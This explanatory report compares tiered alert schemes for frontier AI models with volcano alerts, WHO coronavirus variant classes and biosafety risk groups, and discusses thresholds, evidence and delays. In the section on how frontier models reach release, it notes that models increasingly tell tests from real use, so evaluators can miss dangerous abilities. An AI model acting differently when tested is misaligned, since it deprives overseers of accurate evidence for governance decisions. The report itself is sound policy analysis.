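# Tiered alert categories for newly released frontier AI models

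## What a tiered alert does

A tiered alert scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) assigns each newly released model to one of a few named levels of concern, called tiers, each with its own stated actions. Public health agencies, biology laboratories and volcano observatories use similar schemes. The companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted their own since 2023, and a few legislatures have begun to turn parts of them into law. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, defines the tiers as categories of expected harm that determine in advance which countermeasures apply at each level. Much of the value comes from doing this in advance, because a company has to decide what it would find unacceptable before it has a finished product that it would like to sell.

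Tiered alerts are useful because very few people can judge whether a model would help an amateur culture a dangerous virus, while many more have to act on that judgement, including security teams, insurers, ministers and businesses deciding whether to buy. Volcanologists faced the same problem in December 1989, when a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt, in Alaska. It glided down 4 km before the engines restarted, 1 km above the nearby peaks. According to *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018), the scientist in charge of the Alaska observatory then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. About thirty colleagues, each defending a speciality, expanded it to a six-by-six matrix, but the observatory went back to four colours after the meeting. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted the code in 2005.

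A four-colour alert level leaves out nearly everything the thirty specialists knew. When Fearnley and Beaven interviewed staff and users at the five US volcano observatories, they found that alert levels made people aware that something was happening, but that people needed phone calls, meetings and written statements to understand the situation and how uncertain it was. Some critics would replace levels with probabilities, so that scientists estimate the odds and officials decide what to do. That is a reasonable ideal, but it is hard to apply to AI at present because, as Caputo and colleagues concede, any numerical estimate for some of the harms has unacceptably large error bars. A tier plus a published account of the evidence behind it is probably the best substitute available.

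### The working parts

Anyone designing an alert scheme has to settle seven things, starting with what to measure. US volcano alerts track current activity, while AI companies mostly track capability, meaning what a model can do in a test. Regulators have also used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

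Thresholds are the lines between tiers. In an example with invented numbers, Caputo and colleagues suggest that a society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but refuse 95% and 5%. Measurement can't determine these thresholds, because they depend on how much risk people are willing to bear. A trigger is the evidence or event, such as a release, a test result or an incident, that requires someone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Schemes need both, because a model can cross a threshold and go unnoticed for months if nothing requires anyone to check.

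The next part is the actions, which differ a great deal between existing schemes. The US and New Zealand volcano levels describe the state of the volcano and give no advice, while Japan's specify the danger areas and the extent of evacuation. The remaining parts are the name, the body that decides, and the rule for revision. Most of the public will only ever hear the name. The rule for revision covers the scheme itself as well as individual verdicts. New Zealand, for instance, had separate scales for frequently active and reawakening volcanoes until it merged them in 2014.

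### Hazard and risk

An alert scheme that treats "hazard" and "risk" as synonyms, as everyday speech does, will confuse its users. A hazard is what a thing could do at worst, whatever its surroundings. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, which is also the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), illustrates the difference. A tiger is a hazard wherever it lives because an attack can cause serious injury, but it poses little risk behind the bars of a zoo and far more to someone who meets it in the wild.

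Suppose two AI models are equally good at answering questions about growing viruses. One runs only on its developer's servers, behind filters that block such questions. The other is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the "weights"), remove the protections, and run it privately. The open-weight model poses a greater risk, even though the hazard is the same.

Most testing of AI models measures hazard, because developers find capability tests relatively simple to run and don't have to guess how many people would misuse a model or how skilled those people are. Caputo and colleagues want tiers to reflect the number and skill of likely misusers too, and suggest that governments supply those estimates, since AI companies are badly placed to assess terrorist groups.

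The US Geological Survey (USGS) shows one way to combine the two halves. As USGS (2018) explains, its threat score for a volcano draws on 24 factors and multiplies two sums:

threat = (sum of hazard factors) × (sum of exposure factors)

Exposure includes nearby population, air traffic and power lines. Because the hazard and exposure sums are multiplied, a volcano that produces lava flows where nobody lives scores very low and can score below one that has small explosions beside several towns and an airport.

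### Classification and alert

That same threat score is separate from a volcano's current alert level. Yellowstone ranked 21st among US volcanoes in 2005 and again in 2018, which put it in the "high threat" category. The rank reflected very large explosions in the distant past, signs of unrest and some four million visitors a year, and was meant to help decide which volcanoes need better monitoring. USGS stressed that it had no bearing on whether an eruption was coming. USGS's *Yellowstone Volcano Observatory Monthly Update* (2026) lists the alert level on 1 October 2026 as NORMAL, four days after a small steam-driven explosion had thrown boiling water, mud and rocks at least 30 metres into the air.

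"High threat" and "normal" were both correct, because the rank is a standing classification of the volcano, while the level is an alert that indicates whether something has changed and people should act now. US observatories issue a formal notice whenever the level changes, according to the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*. The two threat rankings, by contrast, were thirteen years apart.

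A scheme for newly released AI models must both classify and alert. Buyers, regulators and the developer's own security staff need a classification because they need to know what kind of model they are dealing with for as long as it is in use. They also need an alert because the arrival of a more capable model is itself the change to warn about, and some precautions are worth little if they start a month late. The two jobs diverge over time. An observatory lowers the alert level when a volcano goes quiet, but a model's capabilities do not subside, though its marginal risk (what it adds to the danger from other available models and tools) may shrink as competitors catch up.

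### How a frontier model reaches release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when it is released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. By that definition, a model leaves the frontier as newer models surpass it, but its hazard does not change, so its alert tier cannot lapse just because the model is no longer new.

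The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make such a model. They collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build a system around the model by adding a chat window, web access, filters against harmful requests, and software, known as scaffolding or a harness, that lets the model plan, use tools and keep notes. Finally, they release it either through their own servers or as open weights, which they cannot recall afterwards.

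Exposure can begin without a public release because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company may use a model internally and never offer it to customers. Partly for this reason, Caputo and colleagues want tiering to start before pre-training, with a forecast based on the planned computation and data. They want it repeated at checkpoints during training, after each training stage, and once the model is in use.

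Even a developer that does all this will release a model without knowing everything it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests neither showed nor ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

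A model's capabilities can also grow after release, even if its weights don't change. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The model scored 33% when researchers made a modest effort to draw out its abilities and 62.2% when they made a strong one. Although this is only one model on one test, a gap that wide could put the same model on either side of a threshold.

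Such gains seem to come more from better software around the model than from better wording. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, reports an experiment that measured the components of this software, called a harness, separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the score, tools 3.3 and middleware (connecting code) 2.2. Changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session, lowered the score by 2.3 points.

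Some of the improvement can come from other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had AI models write scaffolding for a target model, which then took tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. On one platform, scaffolding by stronger models raised scores by 0.31, against 0.17 when the target model wrote its own. These tests are very different from weapons work, and the size of the effect may not carry over. This still makes tiers harder to assign, because the release of one model can change what an older one can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

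### The older schemes and where the comparison fails

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts coronavirus variants into three classes of rising concern: variant under monitoring (VUM), variant of interest (VOI) and variant of concern (VOC). A variant moves up as evidence grows that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or weakens the effect of vaccines and treatments. The classes work mainly as an alert, and the WHO takes variants off the list when they no longer matter.

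Biosafety risk groups are a standing classification in which biologists place each pathogen in one of four groups by the danger it poses to individuals and the community. Laboratories then choose one of four biosafety levels (BSL), or sets of precautions, based on both the pathogen and the work they plan.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on biosafety levels. The term first covered both models and safeguards, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that it has meant only safeguards since October 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. High means a significant increase in existing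 routes to severe harm, and Critical means a meaningful risk of an unprecedented new route, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The analogies are weakest on ownership. A developer decides whether to release a model, so a tier can be assigned before anyone is exposed and can prevent that exposure. Epidemiologists never have this advantage, because nobody decides to release a variant, and it is already infecting people by the time the WHO classifies it. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the advantage, because the model is then in circulation and can't be recalled, much like a variant.

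The model's owner also holds most of the evidence and has a stake in the verdict. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest inside AI companies, where safety teams face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Caputo and colleagues expect the temptation to cut corners to be strongest with the top systems, which also carry the most risk. But developers can also benefit from a credible audit, since a good verdict can help them win government contracts and obtain insurance. A high tier might conceivably serve as advertising, because it certifies that the model is powerful. Countries that report a new virus variant can face travel bans, but they don't have a commercial interest in selling the virus.

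As a variant spreads, many independent laboratories can count genetic sequences and hospital admissions. But for the gravest harms that AI developers worry about, there may be no cases to count until a catastrophe has happened, so whoever assigns a model's tier has to rely far more on tests done beforehand.

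## How the WHO classifies coronavirus variants

The WHO's classification starts with genetic sequences. A laboratory reads the genetic code of the virus in a patient's swab and uploads it, with the date and place of the sample, to a public database such as GISAID. Biologists sort closely related sequences into lineages and give each a label, such as B.1.1.529 or XFG. Most lineages behave much like the ones they came from, and the WHO tries to identify the few that don't while they are still rare.

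### From a sequence to a class

A panel of scientists advises the WHO on which lineages to classify. It began in June 2020 as a working group and later became the Technical Advisory Group on SARS-CoV-2 Virus Evolution, according to WHO's *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 variants*. *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants*, by Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues, describes how the group assesses a new lineage. The group compares the lineage's sequence with that of the 2019 virus, looking first at the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to human cells. It then checks each mutation against a list of mutations with a known or suspected effect on spread, immunity, severity, detection or treatment. The list helps because the same mutations have arisen independently in several lineages, so a mutation's effect in one lineage suggests what it may do in another.

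An alarming set of mutations is only a reason to look for signs of spread. The group considers how fast cases are rising, in which places and age groups, how often infected people pass the virus to their households, and whether hospital admissions are changing. The usual early sign is a growth advantage, meaning that the lineage makes up a rising share of all sequences. If a lineage with share *p* has a constant advantage *s* over its competitors, the odds of drawing it from a random sample grow exponentially:

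p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p(0) / (1 − p(0))] × e<sup>st</sup>

A lineage called PJ.2.1, which scientists first found in Canada in May 2026, shows how quickly a variant's share of infections can grow. It rose from 1.4% of US samples in August to 13.8% in October, according to WHO figures in *Global health officials eye spread of new COVID variant*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The odds of a sample being PJ.2.1 therefore grew about elevenfold in two months, doubling roughly every two and a half weeks. A lineage's share can rise even while total infections fall, and the share alone does not show whether the lineage is growing because it spreads more easily or because it evades immunity better.

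The group uses the Delphi method, rather than a formula, to turn all this into a class. Experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until they roughly agree.

The WHO publishes its reasons alongside a variant's class. In its *Initial Risk Evaluation of NB.1.8.1* (2025), for example, the WHO rated the additional risk from this growing lineage as low and expected vaccines to keep working against severe disease. It noted that cases and hospital admissions were rising in some countries where NB.1.8.1 was widespread, but found no sign that the lineage made people sicker than other variants did.

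### The criteria for each class

WHO's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data* defines a variant under monitoring (VUM) as one that may need prioritised attention. The class is mainly for investigating whether the variant poses an additional threat compared with other circulating variants. A variant of interest (VOI) has changes known to affect how the virus behaves or its potential impact on health, including its ability to spread, cause serious disease, or escape detection or treatment. A greater ability to spread can be enough by itself to make a variant a VOI.

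A variant of concern (VOC) must meet the definition of a VOI and also at least one of these criteria, again by comparison with other variants:

- it can cause a harmful change in the severity of disease;
- it can so impair health systems' ability to care for patients that major public health interventions become necessary;
- it significantly reduces the protection that available vaccines give against severe disease.

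The WHO compares each variant with others in circulation, so its classes measure something close to marginal risk. A variant can cause most COVID-19 infections in a given month and stay in the lowest class if it is no worse than the variant it replaced.

In February 2021, the WHO published its first working definitions, for variants of interest (VOIs) and variants of concern (VOCs) only, in a special edition of its *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update*. It kept the VOI threshold relatively low so that surveillance would stay sensitive to variants that might matter. A mutation with a suspected effect, plus detection in several countries, was enough. The WHO set the VOC threshold high to concentrate attention and resources on the worst variants, "while reducing noise and unwarranted diversion of limited resources". A variant met it only if a comparative assessment had demonstrated a harmful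 change. The WHO could also designate a VOI or VOC on its own assessment, in consultation with its working group, even if the variant didn't meet the listed criteria.

Setting the thresholds this way makes sense if false alarms and missed alarms do different amounts of harm at different levels. A false alarm at the VOI level wastes some laboratory time, while a missed alarm could lose weeks of preparation. False alarms at the VOC level do far more harm because ministers and the public respond to them and may pay less attention to the next alarm.

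The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, uses the same three classes but states how strong the evidence must be for each. ECDC sets out these criteria:

| | VUM | VOI | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that genetic changes affect the virus | Weak | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Predicted growth advantage in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted effect on cases or similar measures | Unclear | Possible | Likely |
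| ECDC carries out a risk assessment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment confirms greater severity, a risk to health systems or weaker vaccines, with moderate or high certainty | Not applicable | No | Yes |

The advantage of this approach is that the WHO can be honest about early designations. Little is known about a VUM, which may prove harmless or very dangerous. The drawback is that a single label has to express both how bad a variant is and how sure anyone is of that. A thoroughly studied variant with a modest effect and a barely studied one with a possibly large effect could both end up as VOIs. The WHO addresses this by reporting its confidence separately. WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring*, on PJ.2.1, rates the additional risk as low "with low confidence", which is much less reassuring than "low" alone. An AI model's tier could include a confidence rating in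 the same way.

### What follows from a class

Most of the actions gather more information about the variant. For a VUM, ECDC asks European countries to sequence a representative sample of cases and share the results promptly. For a VOI, it also asks them to investigate how the variant affects severity, hospitals and public health measures, and to test how well antibodies recognise it or send specimens to a laboratory that can. ECDC opens a shared online file for the variant and writes a risk assessment.

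The countries' list for a VOC is almost word for word the same. The main addition is that ECDC's risk assessment must now set out options for response. In the WHO's 2021 scheme, the top tier also required countries to report the first cases through the International Health Regulations, the treaty on disease outbreaks. The WHO would review its own guidance and carry out a rapid risk assessment if the situation warranted one.

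Neither agency ties lockdowns, border closures or vaccine orders to a class. The WHO advised in 2021 that such measures should follow detailed local data, but many governments still responded to the Omicron designation with travel bans. Because the lower classes trigger so little automatically, the WHO can use them freely. If an AI scheme attached expensive safeguards to its lowest alert, its evaluators would have a reason to hesitate before issuing one.

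### How long designation takes

The table gives the intervals for the three VOCs that each came to dominate worldwide, and for three later variants that the WHO has classified as VUMs. The WHO dates the earliest Alpha and Delta samples only to the month, so their intervals are ranges.

| Variant | Earliest known sample | First class | Made a VOC | Days from sample to first class | Days from sample to VOC |
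|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | September 2020 | VOC, 18 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 | 79–108 | 79–108 |
| Delta | October 2020 | VOI, 4 April 2021 | 11 May 2021 | 155–185 | 192–222 |
| Omicron | 9 November 2021 | VUM, 24 November 2021 | 26 November 2021 | 15 | 17 |
| LP.8.1 | 1 July 2024 | VUM, 24 January 2025 | – | 207 | – |
| NB.1.8.1 | 22 January 2025 | VUM, 23 May 2025 | – | 121 | – |
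| XFG | 27 January 2025 | VUM, 25 June 2025 | – | 149 | – |

The WHO designated Alpha a variant of concern more than two months before it published a definition of the term. Delta took more than six months to receive that designation, and Omicron took two and a half weeks.

Delta's mutations probably contributed to its delay. Subissi and colleagues list 29 changes to the spike protein that laboratories have found to have some effect. Delta has four of them, and one of the four, D614G, appears in all thirteen variants they cover, so it could not single out Delta. Delta also lacks N501Y and E484K, which scientists ranked among the most worrying. The original form of Omicron has seventeen of the 29. The table was compiled in 2022 with hindsight, but anyone comparing sequences in November 2021 could already see that Omicron was unusual.

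Delta's advantage was also hard to measure in the laboratory. It spread mainly because it was more transmissible, and it had only a modest ability to escape immunity. Laboratories tend to agree when they test whether antibodies neutralise a variant, but Subissi and colleagues describe many gaps in the methods for judging infectivity in a dish. Proof that Delta was more transmissible had to come from the epidemic itself. India, where Delta emerged, sequenced only a small share of its cases during a huge second wave, and a sister lineage, Kappa, was circulating at the same time. It was hard to tell how much of the wave was due to the variant and how much to crowds and relaxed precautions.

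Omicron's growth was clear almost at once. One widely used PCR test looks for three viral genes, and a deletion in Omicron's spike gene prevents the test from detecting one of them. Delta, which by then caused nearly all infections, lacks that deletion, so scientists in South Africa could track Omicron through routine test results without waiting to sequence every patient's sample. South Africa reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November, fifteen days after the earliest known sample was taken. The WHO made it a VOC two days later, before anyone knew how severe the disease would be.

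The WHO's recent designations look slow when measured from the first sample, partly because that time includes laboratory work and paperwork. The five VUMs on its list of 4 September 2025 were designated between 90 and 207 days after their first samples, with a median of 121. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traced the first patient sample of that variant in each country it reached. The median time from swab to reported sequence was 18 days, with a range of 3 to 123.

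Much of the remaining time passes while the variant is still rare. South African scientists found BA.3.2 in a swab taken on 22 November 2024, and detections remained infrequent until September 2025. The variant was still not on the WHO's list early that month, more than nine months after the first sample, but it is hard to call that a failure when it had barely spread. The advisory group controls only the final period, from a visible signal to a decision, which lasted two days for Omicron.

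An AI developer can test a model before release, so a delay of several months in assigning a tier would be much harder to excuse than the same delay for a virus.

### Early and late evidence

Researchers can identify some properties of a variant within days or weeks, but others take months. They know the mutations as soon as a laboratory has sequenced the virus. Detecting a growth advantage takes some weeks, depending on how many samples countries sequence. Laboratories can test for immune escape soon afterwards, once they have grown the virus or built a harmless stand-in that carries its spike protein. These tests would happen sooner if researchers could share samples more easily, but Subissi and colleagues report difficulties with international shipping, a lack of central virus collections and fragmented funding.

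Severity takes longer to assess because people fall seriously ill some time after infection, and doctors then have to separate the effect of the variant from that of age, past infections, vaccination and the quality of care. Hospital patients are also more likely than others to have their virus sequenced, which can make a variant look more dangerous than it is. Shakya and colleagues found that two of the first three American patients with BA.3.2 were older adults in hospital, one of whom had been admitted four days earlier for heart treatment. Animal experiments avoid the complications of past immunity, but nobody is sure how well their results match severity in people.

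Loss of vaccine protection against severe disease takes a long time to establish, for much the same reasons. A laboratory can quickly find that antibodies from vaccinated people bind less well to a new spike protein. But that doesn't show how many vaccinated people will end up in hospital, partly because the immune cells that attack infected cells often still work when antibodies fail. To find out, researchers have to wait for enough vaccinated people to catch the variant.

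When the WHO evaluated PJ.2.1, it could report that the lineage had emerged through a saltation event, in which many mutations appear at once, and that its spike protein bound well to human cells. It could also report that antibodies from people who had received recent vaccines neutralised the variant in the laboratory. But it had too little clinical data to draw a conclusion about severity, even though by one estimate the variant accounted for a fifth of US sequences by late October.

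In 2021, an increase in transmissibility was enough to make a VOI into a VOC, and evidence of transmissibility appears fairly early. Since the WHO (2023) revised its definitions, all three additional criteria for a VOC have concerned severity, pressure on health systems or vaccine failure, for which evidence appears late. Applied strictly, the current criteria would probably have delayed Omicron's designation as a VOC by weeks, unless the advisory group had accepted a forecast that hospitals would be overwhelmed. ECDC's wording allows for such a forecast, since it refers to a *risk* of compromising health systems.

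Omicron also shows why waiting for data on severity can be a mistake. It was less virulent than Delta, but Shakya and colleagues note that its arrival brought a surge in cases and hospital admissions. A milder illness can still fill hospitals if many more people catch it. Subissi and colleagues think Omicron's lower virulence was most likely due to chance, and they warn against assuming that the next variant will also be mild.

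Capability tests on an AI model resemble the early evidence about a coronavirus variant. An AI scheme that required proof of actual harm for its top tier would have the same weakness as the WHO's criteria for a variant of concern (VOC).

### How good the warnings were

By 26 March 2022, the WHO had designated five VOCs and eight other VOIs, according to Subissi and colleagues. None of those eight ever became a VOC. By this crude count, most middle-level warnings were not borne out, as the WHO should have expected after choosing a low threshold. Theta, one of the eight, alarmed scientists because it combined several of the highest-ranked mutations, including N501Y and E484K, which Delta lacked, but it spread very little.

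Theta and Delta each have four of the 29 mutations in the table by Subissi and colleagues. A scheme that counted known dangerous mutations would have rated them equally, and one that gave extra weight to the highest-ranked mutations would have rated Theta higher. Subissi and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis suggesting that software could have identified some of the key mutations much earlier, but they accept that nobody can identify a variant of concern from genetic data alone. Earlier identification would help, but it would also flag more variants like Theta.

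The later variant BA.3.2 differs from the strains in the 2025–26 vaccines by about 70 to 75 changes in the spike gene, roughly twice the number that distinguished Omicron in 2021. In a laboratory study of seven variants, antibodies from vaccinated people were least effective against BA.3.2. However, it reached only 10% to 40% of sequences in several European countries and circulated alongside other variants without replacing them. Shakya and colleagues cite two studies in which it bound to and entered human cells poorly, which may have limited its spread.

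An early warning based largely on mutations worked better for BA.2.86. The WHO made it a VUM in mid-August 2023, and in early October it still made up only 1.8% of global sequences. CIDRAP's *WHO upgrades BA.2.86 to COVID-19 variant of interest as US proportions grow* reports that its share had reached 8.9% by the start of November and that the WHO raised it to a VOI later that month. One of its descendants, JN.1, picked up a further mutation and replaced the previously dominant viruses, but by then laboratories had been watching the family for months.

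False alarms at the lowest level have been easy to withdraw. According to its change log, ECDC listed the lineage BA.2.87.1 as a variant under monitoring (VUM) on 2 February 2024 and removed it ten weeks later, on 12 April.

These cases suggest that the lower classes direct attention as intended, but the cases are not a proper evaluation. A proper evaluation would have to include the many lineages that the WHO looked at and never listed, and allow for the effect of the warnings themselves, since a variant may do less damage because governments acted on its designation. There have been only five VOCs, all from the first two years of the pandemic, which is too few to estimate the reliability of the top class with much precision.

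### The current list

In early May 2026, WHO (2026) listed no VOCs, one VOI (JN.1) and four VUMs (NB.1.8.1, XFG, BA.3.2 and KP.3.1.1). It has since added PJ.2.1 as a VUM. NB.1.8.1, XFG and BA.3.2 made up 83% of sequences in the last week of April, even though all three were in the lowest class. XFG had been the most common variant in the world while still a VUM, according to WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026). WHO saw no evidence that any of the three posed more risk than other circulating variants, so their dominance was not a reason to move them to a higher class.

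The WHO now has less data for these judgements, and says that declining and unrepresentative sequencing has made it harder to assess known variants quickly and to detect new ones. According to CIDRAP, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer publishes weekly variant updates. Testing sewage makes up for some of the loss. By 11 February 2026, American scientists had found BA.3.2 in five patients and in 132 wastewater samples from 25 states, and in most states the sewage results came many weeks before the first detection in a patient. But wastewater can't show how ill anyone is, so the evidence that separates a VOC from the lower classes still has to come from hospitals.

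## How biosafety risk groups classify pathogens

Biosafety risk groups classify bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites to protect laboratory staff and people living nearby. The WHO's variant classes, by contrast, rank new versions of a single virus. Many pathogens stay in the same risk group for decades, while a variant may keep its class for only a few months. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research, keeps the best-known list as an appendix to its rules on genetic engineering.

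### The four groups

The table compares the criteria in the April 2024 edition of the NIH Guidelines with those in the WHO's 2004 laboratory manual. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) reproduces the WHO criteria. The examples come from the NIH list. The WHO published only criteria and left each country to draw up its own list.

| Group | NIH criteria | WHO criteria (2004) | Example |
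|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not cause disease in healthy adults | Unlikely to cause disease in people or animals | *Bacillus subtilis* strains that cannot form spores |
| 2 | Disease is rarely serious; prevention or treatment is often available | Can cause disease but is unlikely to be a serious hazard; effective treatment and prevention exist; limited risk of spread | Measles virus |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may be available | Usually causes serious disease but does not ordinarily spread from one individual to another; effective treatment and prevention exist | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* |
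| 4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment is not usually available | Usually causes serious disease and spreads readily; effective treatment and prevention are not usually available | Ebola viruses |

The criteria combine severity, spread and the availability of treatment, and these factors often conflict. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases, but it is in group 2, presumably because the vaccine is very good. NIH also puts rabies in group 2, although it kills almost everyone who develops symptoms. Tuberculosis is in group 3, but it fits the WHO's wording for that group badly because it spreads from person to person through the air. Somebody has to decide which factor matters most in each case, and the NIH Guidelines state that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process".

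Risk groups reflect whether a disease can be prevented or treated as well as how dangerous the pathogen is, so a new vaccine can justify moving a pathogen down a group even if the pathogen itself hasn't changed. NIH also grades each agent by its effect on healthy adults, which leaves out the extra danger to a technician who is pregnant or has a weakened immune system.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

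A risk group describes a pathogen, while a biosafety level (BSL) describes a laboratory and how people work in it. At BSL-1, staff work on an open bench. BSL-2 restricts access and requires a ventilated cabinet for procedures that might splash or spray. BSL-3 adds double doors and inward airflow. At BSL-4, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle pathogens inside sealed cabinets.

Under the NIH Guidelines, a scientist planning an experiment starts with the agent's risk group and then considers factors such as the quantity of the agent, the chance of creating an aerosol and any genetic changes. The institution's biosafety committee approves a containment level, which may be higher or lower than the risk group number.

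The recommended precautions for a single agent can vary with the work. For HIV, which is in group 3, NIH recommends BSL-2 for blood samples from infected patients, a BSL-2 laboratory with some BSL-3 practices and equipment for growing research quantities of the virus, and a full BSL-3 laboratory for industrial volumes. Scientists may culture dengue viruses, which are in group 2, at BSL-2, but NIH recommends a higher level for infecting animals with them.

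Laboratories faced the same problem on a much larger scale with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A technician running a diagnostic test handles the small amount of virus on a swab and often inactivates it early on. A researcher growing the virus produces far more live virus and may release droplets into the air by pipetting or centrifuging it. Until December 2024, the US minimum for growing it was BSL-3, according to Emory University's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Working with SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The University of California, Los Angeles, says it handled patient samples at BSL-2 both before and after that date. Until the change, therefore, work with the same virus in the same risk group called for BSL-2 or BSL-3 depending on the job.

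The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) now recommends at least BSL-2 for both jobs. Local committees can require more, and their rules differ. UCLA accepts animal experiments at level 2 with extra respiratory protection, while Mount Sinai's *ISMMS SARS-CoV-2 updated policy* (2025) keeps them at level 3.

The WHO bases its laboratory precautions for SARS-CoV-2 partly on how it classifies the variant. According to CIDRAP's *Coronavirus Vaccines R&D Roadmap*, WHO guidance from March 2024 lets laboratories grow the virus at BSL-2 or higher, depending on whether the strain is a variant of concern with an unknown biological profile.

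### Why countries disagree

Tian and Zheng found that the American, European and Chinese lists agree on most agents. The table gives some exceptions. China numbers its groups in reverse, with group 1 the most dangerous, so the table converts its group numbers to the usual order.

| Agent | NIH | EU | China (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
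| Dengue virus | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Yellow fever virus | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Kyasanur Forest disease virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Risk group lists differ partly because their criteria differ. The EU and China include agents that may spread through the community in group 3, while under the WHO's 2004 definition a group 3 agent ordinarily does not. China's most dangerous group also includes agents that nobody has yet found in China. This is a sensible precaution against a disease the country has no experience of, but it means that a virus could change group by crossing a border. The WHO expected such differences when it told countries to make their own lists.

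China's reversed numbering has no such justification. It puts Ebola in group 1, which the American scheme uses for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill.

Lists also differ because they serve different purposes. Anthrax is in NIH group 2, but the CDC, the EU and Russia all put it in their highest category of bioterrorism threat. A laboratory list is mainly about accidents, while a biodefence list is about what an attacker could make and spread. Tian and Zheng give the formula that the EU used for its biodefence list:

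T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C

T is the threat, B is a base score that reflects how common the disease is in Europe, M is its mortality, A is its ability to spread as an aerosol, and D is its ability to spread between people. Tr is the availability of drugs and vaccines, which reduces the threat, and C is how easily someone could produce the agent, which increases it. Ease of production matters a great deal to a terrorist but little in a laboratory that already has the pathogen. AI developers worry about both accidents and deliberate misuse, and a single ranking of models could hide the difference between these risks.

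### When readers treat the group as the level

The WHO's 2004 manual warned against assuming that a pathogen's risk group number matches the biosafety level it requires. The passage, reproduced in Alfaisal University's *Classification of infective microorganisms by risk group*, says that the manual's table relates risk groups to biosafety levels but does not "equate" them. Many people equated them anyway; for example, *Pathogen Security*, a journal article about laboratory rules, cites the manual but states that risk group 3 requires biosafety level 3.

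Risk groups are easy to confuse with biosafety levels (BSLs) because both scales normally run from 1 to 4 and the numbers often match. A laboratory that confuses them may spend money on a BSL-3 suite that its work doesn't need, or wrongly decide that BSL-2 is safe for an experiment that sprays a group 2 virus at animals.

### New and engineered agents

A list can only include pathogens that somebody has already named. NIH says its list covers the more commonly encountered agents, and warns that an unlisted agent does not automatically belong in group 1. The list puts the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS in group 3 and all other coronaviruses in group 2. Read literally in early 2020, it would have put SARS-CoV-2 in group 2, alongside the coronaviruses that cause colds. In May 2020, NIH told committees to treat the virus as group 3 for the time being.

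Catch-all entries can also be read too broadly. The group 4 list used to end with "Hemorrhagic fever agents and viruses as yet undefined", which could be read to mean that every undefined virus needed group 4 precautions. NIH shortened the entry to "Hemorrhagic fever viruses as yet undefined" to avoid that reading, according to the Federal Register's *Final Action Under the NIH Guidelines* (2024).

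A species name is a poor guide to danger, even for familiar species. The plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, is in group 3, but NIH puts strains that lack certain pieces of DNA in group 2. The viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 belong to the same species but are now in different groups. CDC tells laboratories not to apply its advice on SARS-CoV-2 to other members of that species.

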